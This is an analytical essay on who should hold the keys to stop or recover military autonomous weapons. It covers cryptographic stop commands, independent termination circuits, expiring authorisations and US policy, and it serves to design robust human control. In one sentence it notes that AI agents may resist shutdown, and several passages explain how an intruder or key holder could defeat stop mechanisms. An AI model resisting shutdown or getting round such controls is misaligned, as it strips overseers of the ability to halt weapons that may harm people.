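# Who should hold the keys to shut down or recover military autonomous weapons

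## The keys in question and who could hold them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross define the term in much the same way, according to Enemark's 2023 evidence to a House of Lords committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*. Britain has no official definition because ministers feared that others would treat one as the starting point for a ban, as the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) explains.

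Armed forces need a way to stop an autonomous weapon when it goes wrong and a way to return it to service afterwards. An enemy would also like to stop it, so the weapon must distinguish genuine commands from forged ones. It does this by checking a credential, which is a secret (usually a cryptographic key) or a device that proves the command comes from someone entitled to give it. Whoever holds the credential has partial control of the weapon. No government appears to have published who holds these credentials, so anyone studying the question has to reason from other weapons, accidents in testing and hypothetical cases.

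In one such case, a navy has 40 armed autonomous patrol boats at sea. Each boat has an assigned area, a list of the kinds of vessel it may attack, and a link to a control room ashore, where a watch officer supervises. All 40 run the same software. One night, boat 17 begins to pursue vessels outside its area. The watch officer cannot tell whether the cause is a fault, a mistaken order or an intruder on the network. Who can stop boat 17? Who can stop all 40 if the others carry the same fault? Who may put them back in service?

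Navies already have similar boats. US Central Command, the American joint headquarters for the Middle East, said that three Corsair drone boats had struck a submarine maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran on 12 July 2026, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). It was the first American use of sea drones in combat. The Corsairs steered themselves to the dock, but people had apparently chosen it as the target, so unlike the invented boats, they probably fell short of the definition above.

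### Four powers

"Stopping" a weapon can mean several things. The most limited is aborting a single attack, as when the watch officer calls boat 17 off the trawler it is chasing and the boat goes on patrolling. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists aborting a task separately from deactivating the system. The distinction affects who can hold the key, because a person aborting an attack has to be watching at that moment, know what the boat is aiming at and act before it fires.

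Deactivating one weapon takes boat 17 out of the fight altogether, temporarily or permanently. Designers choose what the boat does next. Boulanin and colleagues mention stopping, self-destruction and return to a set area, and they note that designers can make a weapon do any of these by itself when it malfunctions or crosses its boundaries. A well-designed boat 17 would therefore have needed no key. But if a fault made the boat miscalculate its position, the automatic stop could fail too, and someone outside would then have to send the command.

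A stopped boat can also be a hazard. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled unexpectedly during a US Navy test the previous month. While officials scrambled to fix the software, a second drone hit the boat and vaulted over its deck.

Deactivating the fleet may be, technically, the same command sent 40 times. Its consequences are of another order, since one message can leave a coast without its patrols. Staffing makes the fleet-wide command more tempting than it sounds. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

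N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of people, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads on them; the last 1 is a safety officer. If each of the 40 boats carries one weapon, the rule requires 40 + 40 + 1 = 81 people. That figure is an illustration, and the rule may not scale to a fleet. Still, a navy that buys autonomous boats to save on crew is unlikely to put 81 people in the control room. A few officers will each oversee many boats, and in an emergency they may not have time to work out which boats are faulty.

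Recovery means restoring a stopped, faulty or compromised weapon to trusted software, keys and command. Someone has to find out what happened to boat 17, reload its software, replace any keys that an intruder may have copied, and declare it fit to sail. This is slow work for engineers. The UK Government counts investigations and system updates among its controls on military AI after use. A thief with only the shutdown credential can idle the fleet, but one with the recovery credential might be able to install new software and change what the boats attack.

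Nothing requires a navy to give all these powers to one office, or to tie them to one key.

### Authority, custody and ability

Legal authority is the right to order the use of a credential. Custody is physical or technical possession of the credential. Ability is the practical means to stop the weapon in time. People tend to assume that whoever has one of these has all three.

In June 2025, the US Navy was testing small drone boats called Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs) in a Californian harbour. Support vessels were towing them out to sea with their autonomy switched off when one drone started up, cut back and forth in front of its towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He escaped serious injury. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quoted a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" but did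 not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it.

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the drone's safety lock. A Reuters source blamed software failures as well as human error, so the operator's mistake may not be the whole explanation.

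The towboat captain was closest to the danger but could not take over the drone. The dock operator could change the drone's state remotely but, under the test's safety rule, should not yet have done so. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands, which in effect gives some control to whoever is standing next to the boat.

In the case of boat 17, suppose the navy's rules allow only the fleet commander to order the deactivation of an armed boat, and the credential for doing so sits in a console in front of the watch officer. Boat 17 has moved out of range of the control room's link, so the watch officer can't use the credential to stop it. The only ship nearby is a frigate whose captain has neither the authority nor the credential. He is the only person close enough to act, but he may have to fire on the boat to stop it.

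Sometimes nobody can shut down a weapon after launch. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, works without a constant link to an operator. Enemark writes that it apparently cannot always be deactivated remotely, although its makers limit how long and how far it can fly. A credential for such a weapon may be useless after launch, leaving control with whoever set the limits beforehand. Enemark also argues that it would be unfair to blame a person who had no means of intervening.

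A key can also be lost along with its holder. In October 2026 the US Navy sent an uncrewed vessel to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asked what happens to such drones if the ship controlling them is lost. If that ship carried the only shutdown credential, commanders ashore would still have the authority to stop the drones but no way to do it.

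"Who should hold the keys" is strictly a question about custody, but the answer also depends on authority and access. A key is of little use to an office that lacks the authority to order its use or cannot reach the weapon.

### The possible holders

The table lists who could hold the keys for the 40 boats. The last column matters because a holder who also commands the boats is checking their own decisions.

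| Possible holder | In the patrol-boat case | In the line of command over the boats? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The squadron's commander and watch officers | Yes |
| Theatre commander | The officer who commands all forces in the region | Yes |
| General staff | The national military headquarters | Varies: some chiefs of staff command, others only advise |
| Civilian side of the defence ministry | Officials under the defence minister | Officials usually not; the minister often |
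| Another ministry | For example interior, justice or foreign affairs | Usually not |
| Head of government | The prime minister or an executive president | Usually |
| Legislature or court | A committee, or a judge with security clearance | No |
| Supplier | The firm that built the boats or wrote their software | No |
| Ally | A state that sold the boats or hosts them | Not normally, unless forces serve under a joint command |

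If units hold the keys, a fairly junior officer may have them. A Navy lieutenant, Sarah Weinstein, commands the division that drove a GARC loaded with explosives into a decommissioned warship during a July 2026 exercise, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026).

Higher up, it can be hard even to tell one military holder from another. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026), citing the US Naval Institute's news service, attributed the Bandar Abbas strike to Central Command and not to the Navy. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) credited Task Force 59, a unit of the Navy's 5th Fleet. The difference may partly reflect the American system, in which a regional command directs forces that the services supply, but neither account establishes who could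 have called the boats back.

"Civilian" is the least reliable word in the table. A US defence secretary is a civilian but sits in the chain of command between the president and the theatre commanders, so giving the secretary the shutdown credential would still leave it with the people who sent the boats to fight. Germany's constitution gives command of the armed forces to the defence minister in peacetime and to the chancellor in a state of defence, so a key that followed command would change hands just as a war began. China has long appointed serving officers as defence minister, so a key held by the ministry there might stay with the military.

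It is better to ask separately whether a key holder serves in the armed forces and whether they help order the boats to attack. An official in a defence ministry's safety branch might do neither. That official would still have some connection to the weapon, since the UK Government says that some of the human decisions that shape an AI-enabled system involve people beyond those who deploy it, "across multiple parts of the MOD and beyond".

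Key holders outside the executive, such as judges and legislatures, are better suited to slower powers than to pursuing a single vessel like boat 17. A legislature could decide every few months whether the whole fleet may keep operating. This is called an expiring authorisation because permission lapses unless a key holder renews it. It would go well beyond the powers parliaments normally get. The UK Government, for example, promises Parliament suitable information about classified programmes, which allows scrutiny but does not let Parliament stop a weapon.

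Suppliers are on the list because they may be the only people who can repair the software. BlackSea Technologies built the GARCs used in the 2025 tests, and L3Harris and Anduril each supplied software to run them. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth close to $20 million, two people told Reuters. A navy that has paused a supplier's contract needs to know whether anyone else can carry out a recovery.

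### Failed and wrongful shutdown

A shutdown fails if boat 17 keeps going when it should stop. A wrongful shutdown stops a boat that should keep operating, because of an error, a stolen key or an abuse of power. Measures that make a weapon easier to stop reduce the risk of a failed shutdown but tend to raise the risk of a wrongful one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single holder fails to act in 10% of the emergencies that call for a shutdown and wrongly sends a shutdown on 1% of patrols. The navy then gives a second person a copy of the credential, and either may act alone. If their mistakes are independent, both fail in only 1% of emergencies (0.1 × 0.1), but the chance of a wrongful shutdown on a patrol rises to about 2% (1 − 0.99²). With ten such holders, it is nearly 10%. Real results are likely to be worse. If all ten depend on one satellite link, they will all fail when it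 goes down, while each extra copy still gives a thief another chance to steal the credential.

Moving the credential from one office to another brings a less tidy mix of benefits and risks. The boats' own unit can see the trawler and act at once, but it has a mission to complete and may hesitate to stop its own weapons. A separate ministry has no stake in the mission, but it knows less about the battle and might halt boats that were behaving correctly or learn of the emergency too late. A supplier may understand the fault best, although a payment dispute could give it a reason to stop boats that work. A head of government can halt the fleet to prevent a massacre, but could use the same power to protect a political ally.

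Whether the boats stop or keep running by default matters as much as who holds the keys. Enemark distinguishes "green-light" control, under which a weapon may attack only if an operator approves, from "red-light" control, under which it proceeds unless an operator intervenes. He is writing about single attacks, but the same choice arises for a boat's permission to operate at all. Suppose an enemy jams the link to all 40 boats. If a key holder must regularly renew their permission, the boats stop when it runs out, and the enemy has caused a wrongful shutdown without stealing a key. If they run until told to stop, a faulty boat 17 cannot receive the order.

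The harm each error does depends on the power in question. Wrongly aborting an attack may lose one target, whereas failing to abort it may kill a trawler's crew. Wrongly shutting down the whole fleet could leave the coast open at a time the enemy chooses. In recovery, carelessness can send a compromised boat back to sea and repeat the original danger, while too much caution can keep a sound boat in port. These differences are a reason not to look for one ideal holder. A ministry could not call boat 17 off the trawler in time, for example, but it may well have a week to decide whether the boat should sail again.

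## How a shutdown or recovery command works

No navy appears to have published its procedure for stopping an armed autonomous boat. But one can piece together a plausible version from ordinary cryptographic practice and from the stopping procedures that designers of other machines have described.

### From order to acknowledgement

Suppose this time the control room's link can reach boat 17. The watch officer reports that the boat has left its area, and the fleet commander, who has the legal authority, orders it deactivated. The officer's console writes a short message: boat 17, deactivate, command number 212, valid for ten minutes.

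The console then signs the message. A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key produces the signature and stays inside the console or on a tamper-resistant card plugged into it. The public key is aboard the boat and can only check signatures, so someone who captures the boat and extracts the key can't use it to forge commands. A simpler method, the message authentication code, uses one secret that sender and receiver share. It is fast, but anyone who extracts the secret from a captured boat can forge commands to that boat, or to the whole fleet if all 40 boats share the same secret.

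The signed message goes out by radio or satellite. An enemy can still record, delay or block it, but cannot redirect it to boat 18 or change "deactivate" to "resume" without invalidating the signature. The signature does not ensure that the message arrives, which depends partly on signal strength. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which sets rules for destroying errant missiles and rockets on American test ranges, requires a signal at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the receiver needs. The signal must be this strong over 95% of the directions around the vehicle, because a tumbling rocket may have any side towards the transmitter.

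The boat's receiver checks that the signature matches a public key it holds, that the key's owner may give this kind of order, and that the message is for boat 17 and hasn't expired. It also checks that the command's number, 212, is higher than the last one it accepted. Without this check, an enemy who had recorded the order could replay it during the ten minutes before it expired and stop the boat again just after the navy had restarted it. Replaying an order to resume might be worse, since it could restart a boat that the navy had just stopped. The receiver has to keep the last accepted number through a loss of power, because if the number reset to zero, the boat would again accept any recorded order that hadn't expired.

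*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, a control scheme for excavators that take instructions from a language model, shows how much a designer can tie to a single command. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), a gateway between the model and the machine issues a permit of this form, shortened slightly here:

L = MAC_K(n, r, H(a), H(T), H(x₀), …, t₀, tₑ)

MAC is the message authentication code, and K is the gateway's secret key. The number n can be used only once, r identifies the request, a is the action, T is the planned movement, and x₀ is the machine's state when the gateway approved it. H turns each of these into a short digital fingerprint, and t₀ and tₑ are the times of issue and expiry. Before the arm moves, the gateway checks again that nobody has withdrawn permission and that the joints have not drifted too far. It also marks the permit as used before releasing the movement,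 so a crash between those two steps may lose a command but cannot cause it to run twice.

For a shutdown, the console should keep sending the order, with a new number each time, until the boat replies. If it sent the order only once and that order was lost, the result might be harmful. Repeating it is safe because stopping a boat twice does no harm.

The boat replies with a signed acknowledgement that command 212 was received, the weapon is locked and the engine is idling, along with its present position. If no reply arrives, the watch officer cannot tell whether the boat missed the order, obeyed it but has a broken transmitter, or received it but did not obey. A frigate captain deciding whether to open fire would want to know which. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats such reporting as part of the stopping system. Its guidance in the Federal Register (2025) divides a flight safety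 system into equipment that terminates the flight and equipment that tracks the vehicle and returns data from it. The navy would also want radar, or another boat's camera, to confirm what boat 17 reports about itself.

### Safe states

A safe state is the condition in which a stopped weapon is least likely to hurt anyone. Switching everything off does not always achieve it.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a design that lets language models fly drones and makes some commands easier to send than others. Orders to land or return to the launch point go through at once, so that no security check delays an emergency recovery. An order to cut the motors needs confirmation, because an aircraft that loses its motors in mid-air falls on whatever is below. The server sends back a one-time token with a plain warning of the consequences,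 and the sender must repeat the order with the token before it expires.

Whether it is safer for an aircraft to land gently or crash at once depends on who is underneath. When a missile range terminates the flight of a remotely piloted aircraft, the Range Commanders Council wants the aircraft to become unstable and unable to glide, so that it comes down inside an area set aside for evacuation. If it glided on, it might reach a town.

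A boat stays afloat when its engine stops, which gives everyone more time to respond. But boat 17 could drift into a shipping lane or be captured by the enemy, and the US Navy's collision in July 2025 showed that a stalled boat endangers others in its own formation. It would be better for the boat to lock its weapon first, then slow down, show lights and hold position until a tug arrives. If the enemy might reach it before the tug, the boat should also erase its cryptographic keys. Locking the weapon separately from the engine also allows a boat that cannot fire to sail home.

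A missile in flight has no resting state. Its operators can destroy it, steer it somewhere empty or keep the warhead from arming, but the body will still come down. The Council requires termination to disable every propulsion system that could reach a protected area, keep the debris within a small area and break up solid propellant without detonating it. Termination cannot be reversed once it begins. A wrongful command would destroy the missile, whereas boat 17 might lose only a night's patrol. That is a good reason for the Council's rule that a receiver must process a valid "arm" command before it will accept "terminate".

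### A separate circuit and a separate officer

The software that picks boat 17's targets should not also decide whether to obey a stop command. A fault that makes it misjudge its position might also make it mishandle commands, and an intruder who controlled it could delete the shutdown routine. AI agents may also resist attempts to shut them down.

Missile ranges have long kept the system that ends a flight separate from the ordinary command link. The Range Commanders Council requires a flight termination system to work independently of everything else on the vehicle, with its own primary power supply, so that a failure elsewhere cannot disable it. A remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot needs two ways to end its flight. The independent system is the main one, and the ordinary command link is a backup that must be unable to override it.

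On a patrol boat, the equivalent might be a small receiver with its own battery, wired to the gun's firing circuit and the engine's fuel supply. It would be easier to inspect than the AI software and harder to subvert. The receiver could lock the gun and stop the engine, but the boat would need its autopilot to hold position in a current or sail home. The navy could have the receiver lock the gun immediately, give the autopilot a minute to stop the boat, and cut the engine only if the autopilot fails.

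At the ranges, the team that launches a missile also does not control the equipment for destroying it. Range safety staff control the consoles, including any physical keys, and operate them during the countdown and flight. The launch team may not activate the termination system without the safety staff's approval. The range commander has final responsibility and cannot transfer it to the launch team. If a vehicle crosses several ranges, one safety office coordinates the arrangements but cannot accept a design on behalf of the others.

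This separation is useful because a team that has spent years building a missile will be reluctant to blow it up, while the safety officer's job is to protect the people beneath it. The ranges separate these duties within government, and often within the armed forces, but this is not civilian control, because the commander of a military range is normally a military officer.

The Council requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95% confidence. Showing this by testing the complete system alone would take about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999). The Council instead treats the requirement as met when the designers follow its rules on construction, component testing and checks before flight, so the figure is an engineering prediction rather than a success rate measured in use.

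Some vehicles now carry an automatic system that makes the decision on board. It compares the vehicle's position and behaviour with limits that people set beforehand, and destroys the vehicle if those limits are broken. Like boat 17, it needs at least two independent tracking sources, because with only one, a navigation error could hide the departure that should trigger the stop. The Council allows an automatic system to replace the officer's command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range, though the system may also work alongside the officer.

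Replacing a command system with an automatic one moves power from the officer at the console during the flight to whoever writes, approves and loads the limits beforehand. The Council therefore requires a way to verify the software and settings remotely.

Missile ranges have an easier task than navies in several ways. They know roughly where a missile should go, they can clear the area beneath it, and most flights are short. The patrol boats may be at sea for weeks among fishing vessels, facing an enemy that would want to trigger their termination systems.

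### Permission that expires

A stop command works only if the communications link is working when something goes wrong. With an expiring authorisation, the boat needs a working link to carry on, because it goes to its safe state if signed renewals stop arriving.

*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to deter chip smuggling, applies this approach to computer chips. A chip must keep passing timed radio checks, and each pass gives it a signed lease with an expiry time. If the lease runs out, the chip stops computing until it passes another check. An earlier design, PowerCATS, overwrote a key after a failed check, so the chip could not start again. But legitimate chips sometimes fail checks too. If each fails 1 check in 1,000 on average, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of failing at least once in 1,000 checks, so a permanent lockout would soon disable most of them.

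If a navy renews a boat's permission often, some renewals will be missed by chance, so a missed renewal should cause a reversible stop and prompt someone to look for a pattern. The scheme in *5G CATS* flags a chip only if it misses 9 or more checks in a window of 1,000. If the misses are independent, that raises a false alarm about once in a million windows. A control room could use a similar rule to tell ordinary radio trouble from a failing receiver on a boat.

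Missile ranges use a harsher version, a loss-of-link timer that can terminate the flight if a receiver stops detecting the expected signal for longer than a set time. One valid message resets the timer on newer receivers. The launch team must estimate how often the timer might destroy a working vehicle and formally accept that risk. Designers can reduce the risk by connecting two receivers so that neither terminates the flight while the other still has the signal.

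The navy has to decide how long each permission should last. Suppose that outages last an exponentially distributed time with mean m, and that a full authorisation of length L begins at the moment the link fails. The authorisation lapses wrongly if the outage outlasts it, which happens with probability

P = e^(−L/m)

A runaway boat continues for at most L, provided the timer is outside the faulty software. The table's mean outage of 2 hours and speed of 30 knots are invented for illustration.

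| Length of authorisation | Chance that an outage stops a sound boat | Longest time a runaway boat continues | Distance it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 61% | 1 hour | 30 nautical miles |
| 3 hours | 22% | 3 hours | 90 nautical miles |
| 6 hours | 5% | 6 hours | 180 nautical miles |
| 12 hours | 0.2% | 12 hours | 360 nautical miles |

With a six-hour authorisation, each outage has a 5% chance of causing a wrongful stop, so the chance of at least one over 20 independent outages is about 64%. The formula also assumes that the boat has just received its authorisation when the outage begins. If the key holder renews it every hour, an outage just before the next renewal leaves only five hours, and the chance of a wrongful stop rises to 8%. The exponential curve is of little use for predicting outages caused by jamming, because the enemy can choose how long they last.

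Forty boats with six-hour permissions need at least 160 renewals a day, and no officer will think carefully about each one. The navy will probably have a server send them automatically. A renewal then proves only that the server is running and the link is open, and whoever controls the server effectively has custody of the key. If renewal is meant to involve a real decision, a person has to make that decision less often, perhaps once a week for the whole fleet, while the server handles the frequent renewals for individual boats.

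Different permissions could also expire at different times. If boat 17's permission to fire lasted an hour and its permission to navigate lasted a day, its weapon would lock within an hour of losing the link, but it could still sail home. The coast would be less well guarded, but the navy would not have 40 boats adrift. A stop command would still be useful while the link worked, because it could end the danger in seconds instead of hours.

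### Recovery

After a tug brings boat 17 back to harbour, the engineers first isolate it. They unload the weapon, disconnect the radios and copy the boat's records before changing anything. They also block its connections to the other 39 boats, in case an intruder is using one boat to reach another.

Then they verify the hardware by examining the processors and memory from outside for added or replaced parts, because the boat's own software cannot reliably show whether someone has altered it. Range rules for re-entry vehicles similarly require termination components intended for another flight to pass fresh tests, including one of the complete system. Engineers must replace any component they cannot test, unless they can show that it will survive the planned number of flights.

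The next step is replacing the software. When the boat starts up, a protected chip checks the new program's signature and runs the program only if the signature is valid. The chip should also block outdated versions, or an intruder could reinstall one with a known weakness. A valid signature shows only who approved the software, so an approved version may still be faulty. If the fault that sent boat 17 out of its area was in the approved version, installing a clean copy will bring the fault back, and the rest of the fleet already has the same fault.

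The engineers also replace the keys, since an intruder may have copied the old ones. The boat generates a new private key for its acknowledgements, the control room records the matching public key, and both stop accepting the old pair. If all 40 boats share a secret, they all need a new one.

Engineers should test the stop command first, because they may need it during every later test. The boat's weapon stays unloaded until all the tests are finished. The engineers then declare the boat fit, the commander agrees to take it back, and a key holder signs an order to resume. Sending the boat back to fight is a separate decision from repairing it, even if one office holds the keys for both.

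Anyone who can carry out these steps can also change the weapon. Boat 17's patrol boundaries, its list of permitted targets and how certain it must be before firing are all set in software or data. In most designs, so is the list of public keys whose commands it accepts. The holder of the recovery credential could remove the shutdown key from that list. A ministry relying on that key could then no longer stop the fleet, and might not know until it tried. The shutdown credential is therefore secure only if the process for approving new software is also secure.

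Changing the software may also have legal consequences. International law requires states to review new weapons before using them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that states should repeat this review if an update or retraining changes a weapon's behaviour, because the forces are no longer using the system that the lawyers examined. On that view, engineers could restore boat 17's old software on their own, but lawyers would have to review a repair that changes how the boat chooses targets.

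The navy could put the public keys for stopping the boat in hardware that updates cannot alter, although replacing them would then mean opening every hull. It could also use a threshold scheme, which requires several key holders to approve new software together. These measures restrain individuals better than institutions, because a navy that holds every key to its boats can remove any lock it has installed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes a similar limit in permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which can stop an individual from launching a weapon but not the military as a whole.

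### Two designs

In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a safety switch for lethal autonomous weapons based on "codified keys". Each key is a record that the weapon generates from its sensor data when it detects a target, rather than a credential held by an officer. It identifies the weapon and the target and records the time, whether the target appears hostile, friendly or neutral, and how much fuel and ammunition remain. A switching system checks the key against a set of rules and permits the attack, forbids it or refers it to a human operator.

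One of the rules aborts an attack if new data reveal a mistake. In Musandu's example, a missile is already on its way to what seemed to be a man planting a roadside bomb when it detects that the target is a toddler playing marbles. Another rule takes effect with a ceasefire, in conjunction with a command centre. An override can cancel an action that the weapon has not completed.

The rules for a disabled weapon are less convincing because two of them conflict. As written, one disarms a weapon that can no longer move and the other destroys it. If a key invokes two rules at once, the system cancels any action it has not yet carried out and waits for another key. A stalled patrol boat could therefore keep generating keys that invoke both rules, and end up neither disarmed nor destroyed. A test might have exposed the conflict, but Musandu reported none and left the source code and implementation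 for others to develop.

The design also moves control from key holders to whoever writes the rules and chooses the sensors. If the sensors misidentify a trawler as a warship, the weapon will still produce a valid key for attacking it.

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) for AI systems in general, and it is closer to the credentials that the patrol boats would need. AULA registers each system and ties it to a legally responsible person or organisation. For a military system, a planner turns the mission plan and rules of engagement into clauses that a machine can check. A separate component tests each proposed action against these clauses, and on a physical weapon a dedicated chip enforces the result.

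AULA combines a stop command with an expiring authorisation. When the weapon receives a revocation, the chip imposes a hardware stop. If the weapon is out of contact, its authority ends at limits the commander set in advance, such as an area, a period or a class of target. Revoking the credential of a system that directs a swarm also cancels the credentials it has issued to the rest of the swarm, so the commander needn't send each one a separate order. AULA would record when the authority ended and when the machine stopped, so an investigator could measure how long the weapon kept going after its authority ended.

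In the proposal's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it expects to lose its link. Its chip blocks any manoeuvre outside its plan, even without a connection. A revocation sent during the outage arrives when the link returns. The drone then stops acting under the plan, but it still needs a safe way to land.

Some of AULA's features come from commercial contracts and don't suit weapons well. Where a contract provides for notice or a chance to put things right, revocation takes effect only afterwards. That delay may suit a software agent that buys office supplies, but for boat 17 the notice period would have to be zero. Blycha and colleagues also leave open whether the body that keeps the register must be independent of those who operate the control system, which for a weapon is close to asking whether one institution should hold all the keys.

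Nobody has yet reported results from a test of AULA. Its designers say it could prevent certain failures, but they call these statements "design claims" that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without AULA, and they plan a separate paper on weapons. Even if the simulations go well, someone will still have to test whether the chip can stop a real boat at sea with a damaged antenna.

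## The case for leaving the keys with the operating forces

The operating forces, meaning the uniformed units and commanders who deploy and use an autonomous weapon, have a strong claim to decide when it should stop and to hold the credential used to sign the stop order.

Suppose six of the patrol boats are escorting a troopship. Boat 17 leaves its area and heads for what looks like a fishing boat on a screen in the capital. The squadron's commander has the troopship's radar picture and a lookout's report that the vessel is carrying explosives. The vessel is two nautical miles from the troopship and doing 40 knots, so it will arrive in three minutes. An official who stops boat 17 to save the supposed fishermen could get several hundred soldiers killed. If the lookout instead reports nets and a frightened crew, the commander will also know before the official does that boat 17 must stop.

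The law of armed conflict already requires commanders to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Robert Work, a retired Marine colonel who was US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, proposed a wider duty in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Commanders would also have to act on evidence that a weapon was breaking the rules of engagement or not performing as expected. If a ministry held the only key, a commander who saw boat 17 attacking fishermen would need the ministry's permission to carry out his legal duty to stop it.

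Work nevertheless opposes a rule that someone must always be able to deactivate the weapon. His example is an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. He fears the rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which could do more harm to bystanders. His argument is persuasive for a munition that flies for a few seconds, but a patrol boat is at sea for weeks, and an officer with a working link may well have time to stop it.

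### Mission command and the distant veto

Officers who object to keeping a key in the capital often appeal to mission command, a doctrine in which a commander explains what a unit must achieve and why, and lets the people nearest the action decide how. It dates from the 19th-century Prussian army, and NATO armies now teach versions of it. Orders from far away tend to arrive late and be based on old information, whereas a junior officer who knows the purpose of an operation can adapt when the plan fails.

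In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two lieutenant colonels who taught law at the US Naval War College, compare an autonomous system to a Marine platoon. The platoon's commander gives it a mission and a goal, and the Marines choose their own methods within the law, the rules of engagement and their standing orders. An autonomous system likewise has some freedom within limits that people set beforehand.

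The comparison fails when those limits no longer fit the situation. A platoon leader who finds a target building full of refugees can call off the assault because she understands what her commander wanted. Boat 17 may not have that understanding, so a person has to supply the judgement. Under mission command, that person would be someone in the squadron, who would then need the means to stop the boat.

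A distant key also lets a politician bypass the chain of command and intervene in a squadron's battle. The standard cautionary example is the Vietnam War, when President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers reviewed bombing targets at Tuesday lunches in the White House. A minister who could only stop the boats would have less power than Johnson had, but could threaten to shut them down unless the navy pulled its patrol line back ten miles. An expiring authorisation would make this easier, since the minister would only have to delay the renewal. A squadron that expected such interference might leave its boats in port or look for a way around the lock.

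However, Johnson was worried about drawing China into the war, and a squadron commander is in no position to weigh that risk. Mission command leaves the purpose of an operation to those higher up, and whether 40 armed boats should be at sea during ceasefire talks is a question of purpose. The doctrine therefore supports local custody of the keys for aborting an attack or stopping one boat much more strongly than it supports local control over the whole fleet. It also gives generals no special claim to the keys, because staff at a military headquarters 2,000 miles away may know as little about boat 17 as ministry officials do.

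### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ash Carter issued the first version in 2012, when he was deputy defence secretary, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 version requires weapons designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate".

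It is more specific about limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Boat 17 would break this rule by chasing vessels outside its area.

The table compares the directive with the four powers over the boats.

| Power | What the directive requires | Who has a role |
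|---|---|---|
| Aborting an attack | The weapon ends an attack that it cannot complete within its limits, or asks for input | The operator |
| Deactivating one weapon | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | "Trained operators" |
| Deactivating a fleet | Nothing specific | Nobody |
| Recovery | Proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly; new approval after substantial changes | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

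The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But it does not require anyone to watch each weapon throughout an attack. Operator-supervised weapons, which people can override before the damage becomes unacceptable, are only one class of autonomous weapon it covers.

The directive does not name a key holder. Its closest reference is to "trained operators", which suggests that the drafters expected the unit to stop the weapon. But an operator could follow a clear procedure that ends with calling another office for a code. The directive also requires protection against interference by "unauthorized parties" without specifying who is authorised.

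Civilians have more say before a weapon enters service. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two civilian under secretaries and the vice chairman, a general or admiral, before formal development and again before fielding. One of the two under secretaries is different the second time. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Once a weapon is in service, responsibility for using it passes to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct American forces in a region or a type of operation.

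A weapon whose algorithms change substantially has to go through the senior review again. If boats like these were American and repairing boat 17 meant rewriting its targeting software, the squadron might have to wait for Pentagon approval, even if it kept the recovery credential in its own safe.

The directive may change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. In late July, Tan (2026) still argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update. No revised text appears to have been made public since the deadline, though the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it.

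The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Military custody would meet that requirement, but so would a key in the civilian defence secretary's office. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that systems in service must be "controllable", but doesn't specify by whom.

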